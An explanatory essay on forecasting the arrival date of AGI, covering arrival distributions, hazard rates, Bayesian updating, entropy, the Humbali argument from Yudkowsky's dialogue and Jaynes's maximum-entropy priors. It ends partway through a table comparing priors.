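# How to set priors and spread over AGI arrival dates under model uncertainty

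## Forecasts of an arrival date and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers, company executives and hobbyist forecasters publish estimates of when the first such system will arrive, usually called "AI timelines". Nobody has enough evidence to name the year, so a careful estimate is a probability distribution over dates. Its shape depends on what the forecaster believed at the outset (the prior), the evidence since then, and how far the forecaster trusts the model, formal or informal, that connects the evidence to dates. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the spread. Some hold that forecasters who admit they may be mistaken should widen the distribution, while others hold that they should move the date later. Testing either claim requires a few terms from probability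 and a clear definition of the event being forecast.

### Reading an arrival distribution

An arrival distribution gives a probability to each date on which a system might first meet a stated threshold for AGI, and a probability to "never". A forecaster can state it year by year (say 6% for 2027 and 11% for 2028) or as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that AGI has arrived by the end of each year. The curve is a running total of the yearly probabilities, so it can't fall, and it levels off below 100% if the forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive.

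The *mode* is the most probable single year of arrival. The *median* is the date at which the cumulative probability of arrival reaches 50%. An *80% interval* runs from the date at which that probability reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%, leaving a 10% chance of earlier arrival and a 10% chance of later arrival or none. The mode and median coincide in a symmetrical distribution with one peak, but AGI forecasts are rarely symmetrical because arrival can't be forecast for a date before today, while there is no latest possible date.

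In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that everyone's distribution should be broad. He reproduces the one then held by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee known for expecting AGI early. Kokotajlo was forecasting the arrival of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

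Kokotajlo's forecast is hard to summarize as a single year. The peak is 2028, but he gave nearly three chances in four to a later arrival. The median, 2030, is a better summary but doesn't show how lopsided the forecast is, with the 10% point three years before the median and the 90% point more than twenty years after it. Ord complains that almost everyone who hears "4 years" takes it to mean between three and five.

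This confusion has already misled newspapers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, January 2026), by the same group, lists several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, that compared the old mode with the output of a new model run at median settings. Those two numbers can differ even when nobody has changed their forecast. However, Kokotajlo's median had moved, from 2028 to December 2030.

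The *hazard rate* is the probability that AGI arrives in the next short period, given that it has not arrived yet. Ord also split Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. Dividing the probability in each term by the probability remaining at its start gives the hazard for that term. Kokotajlo's distribution puts 72% of the probability after the present term, including 35 percentage points in the next term. A forecaster with this distribution who reached January 2029 without AGI, and had learned nothing else, should therefore give a 35/72, or 49%, chance of its arrival by January 2033. The last column below gives yearly averages, because the present term had less than three years left in March 2026, while a full term lasts four.

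| Period | Probability of arrival | Running total | Probability if AGI has not arrived before | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 28% | 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | 49% | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | 35% | 10% |
| Later, or never | 24% | 100% | | |

The most probable single year is in the top row, but the average hazard is higher in the row below. The hazard is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year divided by the probability that it has not arrived before then, and that second probability shrinks as the years pass.

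The bottom row has to cover both "never" and every distant date, which published forecasts often combine. For example, an early-2025 copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave a single probability of 1.7% to everything after 25 December 2199, including both an AGI built in 2300 and no AGI at all. If "never" has any probability, the average arrival date also has no finite value, which is a good reason to quote medians.

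### Updating on evidence and measuring spread

Bayes' rule fixes how far evidence should move a forecast. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*,

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e).

Here P(h) is the prior, P(e|h) is the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true), and P(h|e) is the posterior, the probability after the update.

A forecaster considers two hypotheses, fast progress and slow progress, and gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 under the first and a 10% chance under the second. The forecaster's priors are 30% for fast and 70% for slow, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. A new system then passes a hard test. The likelihood of a pass was 60% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.18 for fast and 0.14 for slow. Dividing each by their sum, 0.32, gives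 updated probabilities of 56% and 44%, which raise the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 to 49%. This assumes that the test result is evidence about the date only because it is evidence about the pace of progress.

If the system had failed, the same arithmetic would have lowered the chance to 22%. Before the test, the forecaster gave a pass a 32% probability, so the two possible updates average out to the original 31% (0.32 × 49% + 0.68 × 22%). A forecaster who expects new evidence to push the date later on average has made a mistake in the current forecast.

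Each year without AGI also shifts some weight to the slow hypothesis, because such a year is more probable if progress is slow. This shift can make the hazard rate fall over time, as it does in the 2033 row of the table.

Spread can be measured by the 80% interval or by entropy, which takes the whole distribution into account. For a list of possibilities with probabilities *p*, entropy is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*), in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of four periods, the entropy is 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the period. If one period has 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Kokotajlo's four rows come to 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2. Entropy depends on how the calendar is divided into periods, and so on a choice of which stretches of time count as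 equally large (a base measure). This choice matters a good deal for maximum-entropy priors.

### Three reasons for a wide distribution

Two forecasters can publish the same curve for different reasons, and the reason decides what would narrow it.

Some of the spread comes from chance events that even a perfect understanding of AI would not let us predict. Ord notes in the Forethought essay that before 2035 an investment bubble may burst and take the leading AI companies with it, or China may invade Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips.

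Spread also comes from uncertain parameters within a model. The AI Futures Project runs a simulation that extrapolates, among other things, the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability, and its doubling time is one of the simulation's parameters. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the median estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon needed for an "Automated Coder" from three years to one. That milestone is reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. These and some smaller changes moved Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

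Modellers turn uncertainty about parameters into a distribution over arrival dates by drawing many sets of parameter values at random and running the model on each. Running it once with every parameter at its median can give a date that differs from the median of that distribution. Suppose AGI needs two independent ingredients and the forecaster's median date for each is 2030. The single run gives 2030, but the probability that both ingredients are in place by then is only one in four.

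Sampling a model's parameters does not account for model uncertainty, the possibility that the equations are wrong, so a forecaster has to add it from outside the model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Eli Lifland accounts for model uncertainty by stating an "all-things-considered" forecast separately from the model's output. According to the AI Futures Project post, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's as of January 2026. Lifland's median for an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because Lifland thought the model was too slow in its last stretch, where it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

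Two publications from November 2026 conflict just as sharply. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using usage data from inside OpenAI and Google, that benchmark-based forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in real work and that the gap is growing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) found in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their model had been too cautious. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The modellers interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based distribution had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

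They responded in two ways, one addressing parameter doubt and the other model doubt. First, they kept the model and discarded every simulated history that didn't match the new estimate, which applies Bayes' rule to the parameters. Second, they proposed hypotheses about why the model itself had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

Forecasts from different models can differ by more than the spread within any one model would suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tabulated forecasts as they stood in 2022. A model that estimated the computing power needed for transformative AI by comparison with brains and evolution gave a 47% chance by 2050. Another, which started with a prior set at the field's beginning and updated on decades of failure, gave 11%. Both distributions were very wide, but neither accounted for the possibility that the other model was right.

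### What counts as arrival

Even someone who knew the whole future might be unable to name the year AGI arrives, because the term is vague. Ord compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud. They can see from the valley that the path enters the cloud, but the haze thickens so gradually along the path that they can't say when they went in. The concept of AGI is useful for planning far ahead but becomes less useful as AGI gets closer.

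By 2026 people were arguing over whether AGI had already arrived. Ord reports that a piece in *Nature* argued in February that the best existing systems should count as AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said he wished everyone could agree that we had "whooshed by" it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked about this at Davos in January and answered "absolutely not", in an exchange that Marcus (2026) transcribes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. In September Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, said it was premature to declare AGI achieved, despite recent claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

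Much of this is a dispute about what counts as AGI. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the entire range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Hassabis requires all human cognitive capabilities plus physical skill. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it derives general relativity, as the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes. Metaculus uses a checklist for its question on the first general AI system, which a mirror site carries as *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The question requires one unified system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in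 which judges question it by text, image and audio and try to identify it as a machine. The Longterm Wiki summary of the criteria adds robotic ability and high scores on question-answering and programming benchmarks.

The choice of threshold can affect a forecast more than anything else. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median arrival date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). The answers also differed greatly depending on whether respondents gave the probability of AGI by a set year or the year by which AGI would reach a set probability.

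### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. CNA reported that he was still "comfortable" with that estimate in September 2026. Other forecasts from the same autumn use different thresholds.

| Forecaster | Threshold | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, September | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | CNA |
| Demis Hassabis, October | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 | Free Press Journal |
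| Metaculus users, October | First general AI system | Median 8 November 2030; middle 50% from March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus users, October | First "weakly general" AI system | Median 3 September 2027; middle 50% from September 2026 to November 2029 | Metaculus |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster | Lifland and colleagues |

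Legg and Hassabis probably disagree about when AGI will arrive, although both seem to point to 2028 or so. In December 2025 Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Counted from the start of 2028, that means 2031 to 2034, and full AGI is closer to what Hassabis has in mind. Hassabis's forecast has also changed quickly, from five to ten years at Davos in January to "2030 plus or minus a year" by about the end of May and then to two or three years in October. None of these ranges came with a probability, so a reader can't tell whether they mark a median, a mode or an interval. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis has acknowledged that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously, which is another reason not to read the numbers too precisely.

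The Metaculus ranges cover the middle 50% of the forecast, from the 25% point to the 75% point, so comparing them directly with Kokotajlo's 80% interval makes the crowd look more certain than it is. The ranges have narrowed, though. In October 2025, Metaculus showed a median of June 2033 for the general system, and the middle 50% was nearly seventeen years wide. A year later it was about eight and a half years wide. The 25% point of the "weakly general" forecast, 23 September 2026, had already passed when the page showed it in late October. Some users may not have revised old predictions, or may suspect that an existing system already qualifies.

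The AI Futures Project figures replace Kokotajlo's March distribution and are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much. The group also expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), gives that milestone a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and points out that a pause would lengthen all such timelines. An unconditional forecast would also have to account for the chance of a slowdown, so it would normally be later than the conditional one.

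## The argument that admitting doubt should push the date later

Critics sometimes tell forecasters who expect AGI soon that they should move the date later if they admit they could be wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) gave this argument to an invented character, Chris Humbali, and asked readers to decide whether it was sound before reading the reply.

The essay is an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, appears as "Eliezer" and argues with a series of people who predict when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with brains or with evolution. The last of them represent Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation whose researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote a report on the question in 2020. Her report forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. It gave a 10% chance of this by 2031, 50%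 by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The dialogue gives the report's median as 2050. Yudkowsky declines to name a year himself, but admits to behaving like someone whose median falls well before 2050.

Humbali thinks that this gap obliges Yudkowsky to move, and offers three premises:

1. A forecast with an earlier median packs more probability into each year, so it has lower entropy.
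2. Forecasters who may be wrong should move their forecasts towards maximum entropy.
3. Moving towards higher entropy makes the median later.

If all three premises are true, doubt alone pushes the date later. The doubt has to be generic, with no extra premise about what the mistake might be. A forecaster who learns that chip factories take longer to build than expected also has a reason to move the date later, but that is ordinary evidence and doesn't need Humbali's argument.

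Humbali is a caricature, and the dialogue's Open Philanthropy characters point out that the foundation never argued this way. But Yudkowsky wrote the character after meeting someone who was puzzled, and even offended, that a person could be less than totally confident in an early forecast and not move it towards Open Philanthropy's.

### Why the argument is tempting

Humbali is right that higher entropy means a later median when the forecasts being compared have the same shape. Making every date in an arrival distribution twice as far away doubles the median and adds one bit of entropy. For example, an even spread over the next 50 years has 5.6 bits and a median of 25 years, while an even spread over the next 100 has 6.6 bits and a median of 50. The same relation holds, apart from rounding to whole years, between two forecasts that each assume a constant hazard rate. People who picture a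 timeline as one number with a margin of error are in effect comparing forecasts of the same shape, so for them a less certain forecast is also a later one.

Because AGI can't arrive before today, a forecast concentrated in the next few years also has little room to spread except towards later dates. The commenter davidad, replying under Yudkowsky's essay, compared this spreading to the diffusion of heat. If probability diffuses outwards from the years where it is concentrated, and the present blocks it on one side, it keeps drifting into the future forever and the median keeps moving later.

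Working forecasters do sometimes adjust in Humbali's direction. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. His main reasons were unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and possible shortages of training data, which the model left out.

### Entropy and the median can move separately

Once two forecasts differ in shape, the link breaks. Suppose one forecaster spreads 60% of the probability evenly over the next 10 years and the other 40% evenly over the following 990. Each of the first ten years gets 6%, and each later year gets about 0.04%. The entropy is

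0.6 × log₂(1/0.06) + 0.4 × log₂(990/0.4) = 2.4 + 4.5 = 6.9 bits.

The cumulative probability reaches 50% after a little over eight years. A second forecaster, who spreads probability evenly over 50 years, has a median three times as far away, but that distribution has less entropy.

| Forecast | Entropy, counted by year | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Even over 50 years | 5.6 bits | 25 years |
| 60% over 10 years, 40% over the next 990 | 6.9 bits | 8 years |
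| 50% over 25 years, 50% over the next 975 | 8.3 bits | 25 years |

So an earlier median doesn't imply lower entropy. Humbali says that an early forecaster concentrates more probability into each year, which is correct on average for the years before 2050. But that forecaster has less probability left for the years after 2050 and may spread it very thinly. In the example, about two-thirds of the entropy comes from the 40% that lies beyond the first decade. Doubling the length of that tail would add 0.4 bits and leave the median at eight years. Entropy counted by year depends largely on how far into the future a forecaster extends the tail, which has little to do with what people usually mean by being unsure about AGI.

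The table also shows that raising entropy doesn't necessarily make the median later. The middle row has 1.3 bits more entropy than the top row, but its median is about 17 years earlier. The bottom row has 2.7 bits more than the top row and the same median. davidad qualified the heat comparison in this way, noting that a forecaster can hold the earlier half of the distribution fixed and raise the entropy without limit by stretching the later half.

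Adding uncertainty to a cautious forecast can also make it earlier. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, suggested moving some probability from the peak of Cotra's forecast, around 2050, to earlier years, especially the very near ones, which had little. An invented forecast with a similar peak gives 5%, 15%, 45%, 25% and 10% to the next five decades. Its entropy, counted by decade, is 1.98 bits, and its median is about 27 years away. Moving 25 percentage points from the third decade to the first raises the entropy to 2.23 bits and brings the median forward to between 22 and 23 years. The change removes the original forecaster's fairly high confidence that AGI would not come within ten years.

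Earlier in the dialogue, Humbali had used a different rule. Defending an estimate that evolution needed 10⁴³ computer operations to produce human intelligence, Humbali claimed that an unknown error was equally likely in either direction, so it should widen the interval without moving the middle. Kokotajlo did something similar in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update. Unsure whether factors outside the model made AGI more likely to come early or late, Kokotajlo weighed them, kept the median and widened the forecast in both directions. The resulting forecast gave about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still no AGI in 2050.

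### A median 50,000 years away

Yudkowsky replies that the argument proves too much. His example is a forecaster whose median for AGI is 50,000 years from now. A footnote gives a possible rationale, which is that our species has existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI and so may need about as long again. Humbali agrees that this forecast has very high entropy and calls it too unconfident, since we know something about how people might build AGI.

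Yudkowsky then points out that someone with that median is about 99% sure AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years. Humbali has to admit that anyone who announced this would sound overconfident.

The exact figure depends on the shape of the forecast. It is 99% if the probability is spread evenly over 100,000 years and 98.6% if the hazard rate is constant. It is 98% under a rule that fits the footnote, which gives a wait that has lasted 50,000 years a 50/51 chance of lasting 1,000 more. The even spread has 16.6 bits of entropy when counted by year but only 0.08 bits for whether AGI arrives within 1,000 years, so whether it looks humble or overconfident depends on the base measure.

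Humbali could fairly answer that nobody proposed going all the way to maximum entropy. A forecaster might, for example, give only 5% weight to the 50,000-year forecast. For the forecaster whose median was just over eight years, this delays the median by about five months, a modest concession that isn't obviously absurd. But the delay comes from the 50,000-year forecast's late median, not its entropy. Giving the same weight to a forecast with equal entropy and a median of five years would bring the forecaster's median forward.

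In the dialogue, Humbali instead retreats to the position that a forecast spread over the next century, with a median in 30 years, is "about as uncertain as anybody could possibly be". A wider forecast would imply that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and a narrower one would imply that it probably will. Both conclusions seem overconfident to Humbali.

The same reasoning could be used to defend any median. Someone whose median is eight years away is as undecided about the next eight years as Humbali is about the next 30, and could equally call Humbali overconfident for thinking AGI probably won't arrive within eight. Humbali needs a reason why an ignorant person should give AGI even odds of arriving within 30 years rather than some other period, but offers none.

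Humbali's retreat also means giving up entropy as the standard, since the forecast Humbali now recommends has far less entropy than the 50,000-year one. Humbali now demands only that other people revert to this forecast because it is the "base rate". Yudkowsky asks what people should do if they consider that forecast just another guess, based on reasoning they have examined and rejected. Humbali replies that this would be overconfident, and soon appeals to what respectable people think, which is an appeal to deference and needs a separate defence.

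### Doubt that the forecast already contains

None of this refutes the premise that possible error should move a forecast towards maximum entropy. Several readers who attempted Yudkowsky's exercise disputed that premise directly. Adele Lopez wrote that the uncertainty must already be "priced in", so the distribution shouldn't change until new evidence arrives. Ben Pace reached the same answer, reasoning that Yudkowsky had surely considered that he might be mistaken before settling on a view.

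Suppose a forecaster has a model that gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within 15 years. The forecaster is 80% confident that the model is sound, and would otherwise fall back on a 20% chance. The forecast is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%, or 52%. If a critic asks "What if you're wrong?", the forecaster has already subtracted eight points for that possibility. Making the same adjustment again gives 45.6%, and the critic can repeat the question. After ten rounds the forecast is 24%, and the model has almost no influence left, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. CronoDAS, another commenter, objected to this regress, arguing that if forecasters must add uncertainty every time someone asks the question, no amount is ever enough.

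Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Evidence should move a forecast only if it is more probable under some hypotheses than others. A critic can ask "What if you're wrong?" just as easily when the forecaster is right, so the question by itself is no reason to change the forecast. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in the dialogue, where the objection sounds just as forceful after a forecaster finds and corrects an error as it did before.

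Humbali still objects that Yudkowsky may have wide intervals but is treating the whole distribution as certain. This is a reasonable worry about people, but it doesn't identify an extra kind of uncertainty that probabilities can't express. Someone unsure which of two distributions to use can take a weighted average of them, as in the example above, and get a single distribution that includes the doubt about both.

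"Priced in" describes a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from what they know, and real forecasters haven't. Some publish a model's output without allowing for the model being wrong, and for them the critic's question is a useful reminder. Yudkowsky accepts something like this, and says the question is mainly for "children", of whatever age, who have never considered that they might be mistaken.

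A harder case is a forecaster who allowed for error and then found a large one. The AI Futures Project published a model in April 2025 alongside its scenario *AI 2027*. By December it had found an unnoticed assumption in the model. If AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever in the model, as though further improvements never became harder to find. The model also had a bug in how it filled in AI's contribution between the present and full automation of coding. Fixing these problems, and adding factors such as the computing power needed for experiments, moved the median date for full coding automation about three to five years later. The group reported that these changes had shifted its views more than new evidence about the world had.

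A perfect Bayesian would never change their mind by rereading their own work. These forecasters did, so a general assurance that doubt was already in the numbers would have been partly false. Lifland had made some allowance for doubt. In April 2025 the model's output for a "superhuman coder" was December 2028, and Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because the model might be flawed or incomplete. The corrected model gave 2032, so the allowance was in the right direction but too small.

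That experience also led Lifland to lengthen the new model's forecast in December 2025, though by less, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Lifland had a record of one earlier model erring in a known direction, so the adjustment only looked like Humbali's argument. Yudkowsky reports a similar habit of shifting AGI dates a little later because events have tended to run slower than expected. Both use evidence about the direction of their past errors, which the generic question leaves out.

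Evidence that a model is wrong can point to an earlier or a later date, even for one forecaster on one day. The AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's January 2026 corrections moved his date for the Automated Coder later. They moved his date for an AI that matches top experts earlier, because the model left out some kinds of automation. A rule to lengthen forecasts in response to doubt would have moved that second date later.

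### More spread without more agreement

Even if doubt did call for more entropy, it would not follow that Yudkowsky should move towards Open Philanthropy's forecast in particular. Humbali concludes that he should because that forecast has more entropy, but a forecast can become less certain in many ways, and only some of them would bring it closer to Open Philanthropy's.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the average extra surprise, in bits, from relying on one forecast when another is correct. If a cautious forecast is correct and gives each period a probability *q*, while an early forecast gives it *p*, the divergence of the early forecast from the cautious one is the sum of *q* × log₂(*q*/*p*) over all periods. It is zero when the two forecasts are identical.

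Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance that AGI arrives between 10 and 20 years from now, because one research problem seems likely to take about that long. The forecaster then begins to doubt this estimate. The problem might be easier than it looks, which would move some of the 85% into the first decade, or harder, which would move some into the third. The table compares these two revisions with a cautious forecast, which has the highest entropy in the table.

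| Forecast | Years 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | Entropy, by decade | Median | Divergence from cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 85% | 5% | 5% | 0.85 bits | 15 years | 0.75 bits |
| Widened towards the present | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 1.47 bits | 11 years | 1.00 bits |
| Widened towards the future | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | 1.47 bits | 20 years | 0.37 bits |
| Cautious | 5% | 45% | 25% | 25% | 1.73 bits | 20 years | 0 |

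The two widened forecasts contain the same four percentages in a different order, so their entropy is identical. Widening towards the future moves the forecast closer to the cautious one, while widening towards the present moves it further away. The divergence isn't symmetrical, but measuring it in the opposite direction gives the same ranking: 0.55 bits for the original, 1.19 after widening towards the present and 0.27 after widening towards the future. A forecaster who knew only that entropy ought to rise could not choose between them.

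TekhneMakre, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, traced the mistake to treating Open Philanthropy's forecast as a vaguer version of Yudkowsky's, when it makes specific assumptions of its own. For that forecast, Cotra estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match a brain and how much computation it would take to train one. She then assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky expects researchers to reach AGI by a different route that needs less computation. Losing confidence in his view of how soon they will find it is not a reason to believe in the two-to-three-year halving time, or to believe that researchers will reach AGI by training a brain-sized network.

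## Maximum-entropy priors over dates

A forecaster who no longer trusts a model needs something else to rely on. Humbali proposed maximum entropy, which is also the name of a respectable statistical method that the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957 for turning partial knowledge into probabilities. The method requires more inputs than Humbali supplied, and some of them are hard to find when forecasting dates.

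### Jaynes's principle

The maximum-entropy principle grew out of Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which gave a formula for entropy unrelated to heat. Holmes writes in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes held that someone who knows nothing should give every possibility the same probability, and that someone who knows more should use all of that information and nothing else. To do this, they write what they know as constraints and pick the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy them.

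If we know only that a die has six faces, the maximum-entropy distribution assigns 1/6 to each. Suppose someone then reports that its throws average 4.5, rather than the 3.5 expected of a fair die. Many distributions have that average. One puts half the probability on 4 and half on 5, but it rules out the other four faces without evidence. The maximum-entropy distribution with that average assigns 5.4%, 7.9%, 11.4%, 16.5%, 24.0% and 34.7% to faces 1 to 6, so each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one before.

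Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, started from the requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Maximum entropy meets this requirement because it leaves no room for personal taste once the constraints are written down. Jaynes also supported the rule with a counting argument. If someone repeats an experiment many times, some sets of frequencies can arise in far more ways than others. In 100 tosses of a coin, about 10²⁹ different sequences contain 50 heads, nearly 190 million times as many as contain 20. Among the sets of frequencies that satisfy the constraints, the one that can arise in the most ways numerically equals the maximum-entropy distribution.

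AGI will first arrive at most once, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it directly. Jaynes thought the maximum-entropy rule needed no repeated experiment, since the distribution describes what a person knows. But repetition also lets physicists check their constraints. Around 1900, J. Willard Gibbs's entropy calculations of this kind predicted the wrong heat capacities because they lacked a constraint, later found to be the discrete energy levels of quantum theory. Jaynes considered the method most useful when it failed like this. An AGI forecaster can't detect a missing constraint this way, because a single arrival date is compatible with almost any wide distribution.

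Jaynes's paper also gives a reason not to treat low entropy as a fault. Mr. A knows two averages, and Mr. B knows the same two and a third. Mr. B's maximum-entropy distribution can't have more entropy than Mr. A's, because every distribution that fits Mr. B's facts also fits Mr. A's. Mr. B is justifiably more certain unless the third average is what Mr. A would have predicted. Low entropy in an AGI forecast may therefore come from overconfidence or from knowledge, and a reader can't tell which from the entropy alone.

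### Entropy relative to a base measure

A die has six faces, and everyone counts them the same way. The wait until AGI is a continuous quantity, and people often extend Shannon's formula to such quantities by replacing the sum with an integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. Jaynes objected that nobody had derived this version. Its value also changes when the forecaster switches from the wait to, say, the logarithm of the wait, although the forecast is the same. Starting from a list of separate points and letting them crowd together leads to a different formula:

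H(p) = −∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx

Here *m* is the base measure, the density of points along the scale. A constant *m* gives every year equal weight, while *m*(*x*) = 1/*x* gives every doubling of the wait equal weight, so the stretch from 1 to 2 years gets the same weight as the stretch from 100 to 200.

This is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the forecast and the base measure, so maximising entropy means choosing the distribution that diverges least from *m*. With no constraints, that distribution is *m* itself, rescaled to sum to one. This is why davidad, commenting on the Humbali exercise, thought "the principle of minimum updating" would be a better name for the method.

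Bayes' rule gives the same answer as choosing the distribution closest to the prior that fits a new fact. For example, if a forecaster starts with 1/6 for each face of a die and learns that the throw was even, both methods give 1/3 each to 2, 4 and 6. The online essay *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* develops this connection. It also explains the absence of constraints in terms of how much a person expects to learn from an observation. The more they expect to learn, the less they are assuming they already know.

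Under this formula, any forecast has maximum entropy if it is used as the base measure, which is a problem for anyone who uses entropy to judge other people's forecasts. davidad argued that Humbali was confused about this in both directions. Humbali first treated equal weight per year as the only possible base measure. Later, in retreating to a forecast spread over the next century, Humbali used a personal prior as the base measure, and by that standard no forecast could be more uncertain than that prior.

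### Equal weight for every year

No probability distribution can give equal weight to every year of an unlimited future. If each year gets the same positive probability, however small, the total is infinite, and if each year gets zero, the total is zero. Statisticians call a prior with an infinite total *improper*.

With this base measure, there is no maximum-entropy distribution, because an even spread over *N* years gains one bit of entropy every time *N* doubles. The chance of AGI within the next decade meanwhile falls from 1% when *N* is 1,000 to 0.001% when *N* is a million. A forecaster who kept increasing *N* to raise entropy would become almost certain that AGI won't arrive within any fixed period.

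Cutting off the future at some date makes the total finite. davidad tried an absurdly large cut-off, the largest number of years that a standard 64-bit floating-point format can store, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. An even spread up to that cut-off is a legitimate probability distribution, but it gives AGI less than one chance in 10²⁹⁹ of arriving in the next billion years. The cut-off makes the arithmetic work but doesn't justify weighting the years equally. A modest cut-off has the same defect, though it is harder to notice. The choice of cut-off determines the median, which is 500 years for an even spread over 1,000 years and 100 years for one over 200.

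Improper priors are often harmless in ordinary statistics because a few observations turn them into proper posteriors. Jaynes derived one for trials with an unknown chance of success, θ. It is proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which concentrates weight near θ = 0 and θ = 1. Jaynes thought this suited a chemist who finds an unlabelled compound, sees one small sample dissolve in water, and immediately concludes that the rest will too. The posterior is proper after one success and one failure.

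If every trial has failed, however, the distribution stays improper, with its weight overwhelmingly on a zero chance of success. Someone who treated each year of AI research as a trial, and held that no system had yet met the threshold, would have to conclude that AGI is almost certainly impossible. But Jaynes meant this prior for people who don't know whether success is physically possible. AGI forecasters already know that general intelligence is possible, because human brains have it.

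### Three priors for the same wait

Three priors that could each be called neutral give very different forecasts. The first spreads the probability evenly over the next 1,000 years. The second, the *log-uniform* prior, spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the wait, from 1 year to 1,000, so the periods from 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 get a third each. For the third, the forecaster fixes only the mean wait, at 30 years, and maximises entropy relative to equal weight per year. The result is an *exponential* distribution, p(t) = (1/30) × e^(−t/30), with a constant hazard rate of about 3.3% a year. It needs no cut-off, because the fixed mean limits how much probability long waits can have.

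| Prior | Median wait | AGI within 10 years | No AGI within 100 years | Entropy, counted by year | Entropy, counted by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over years, up to 1,000 | 500 years | 1% | 90% | 10.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
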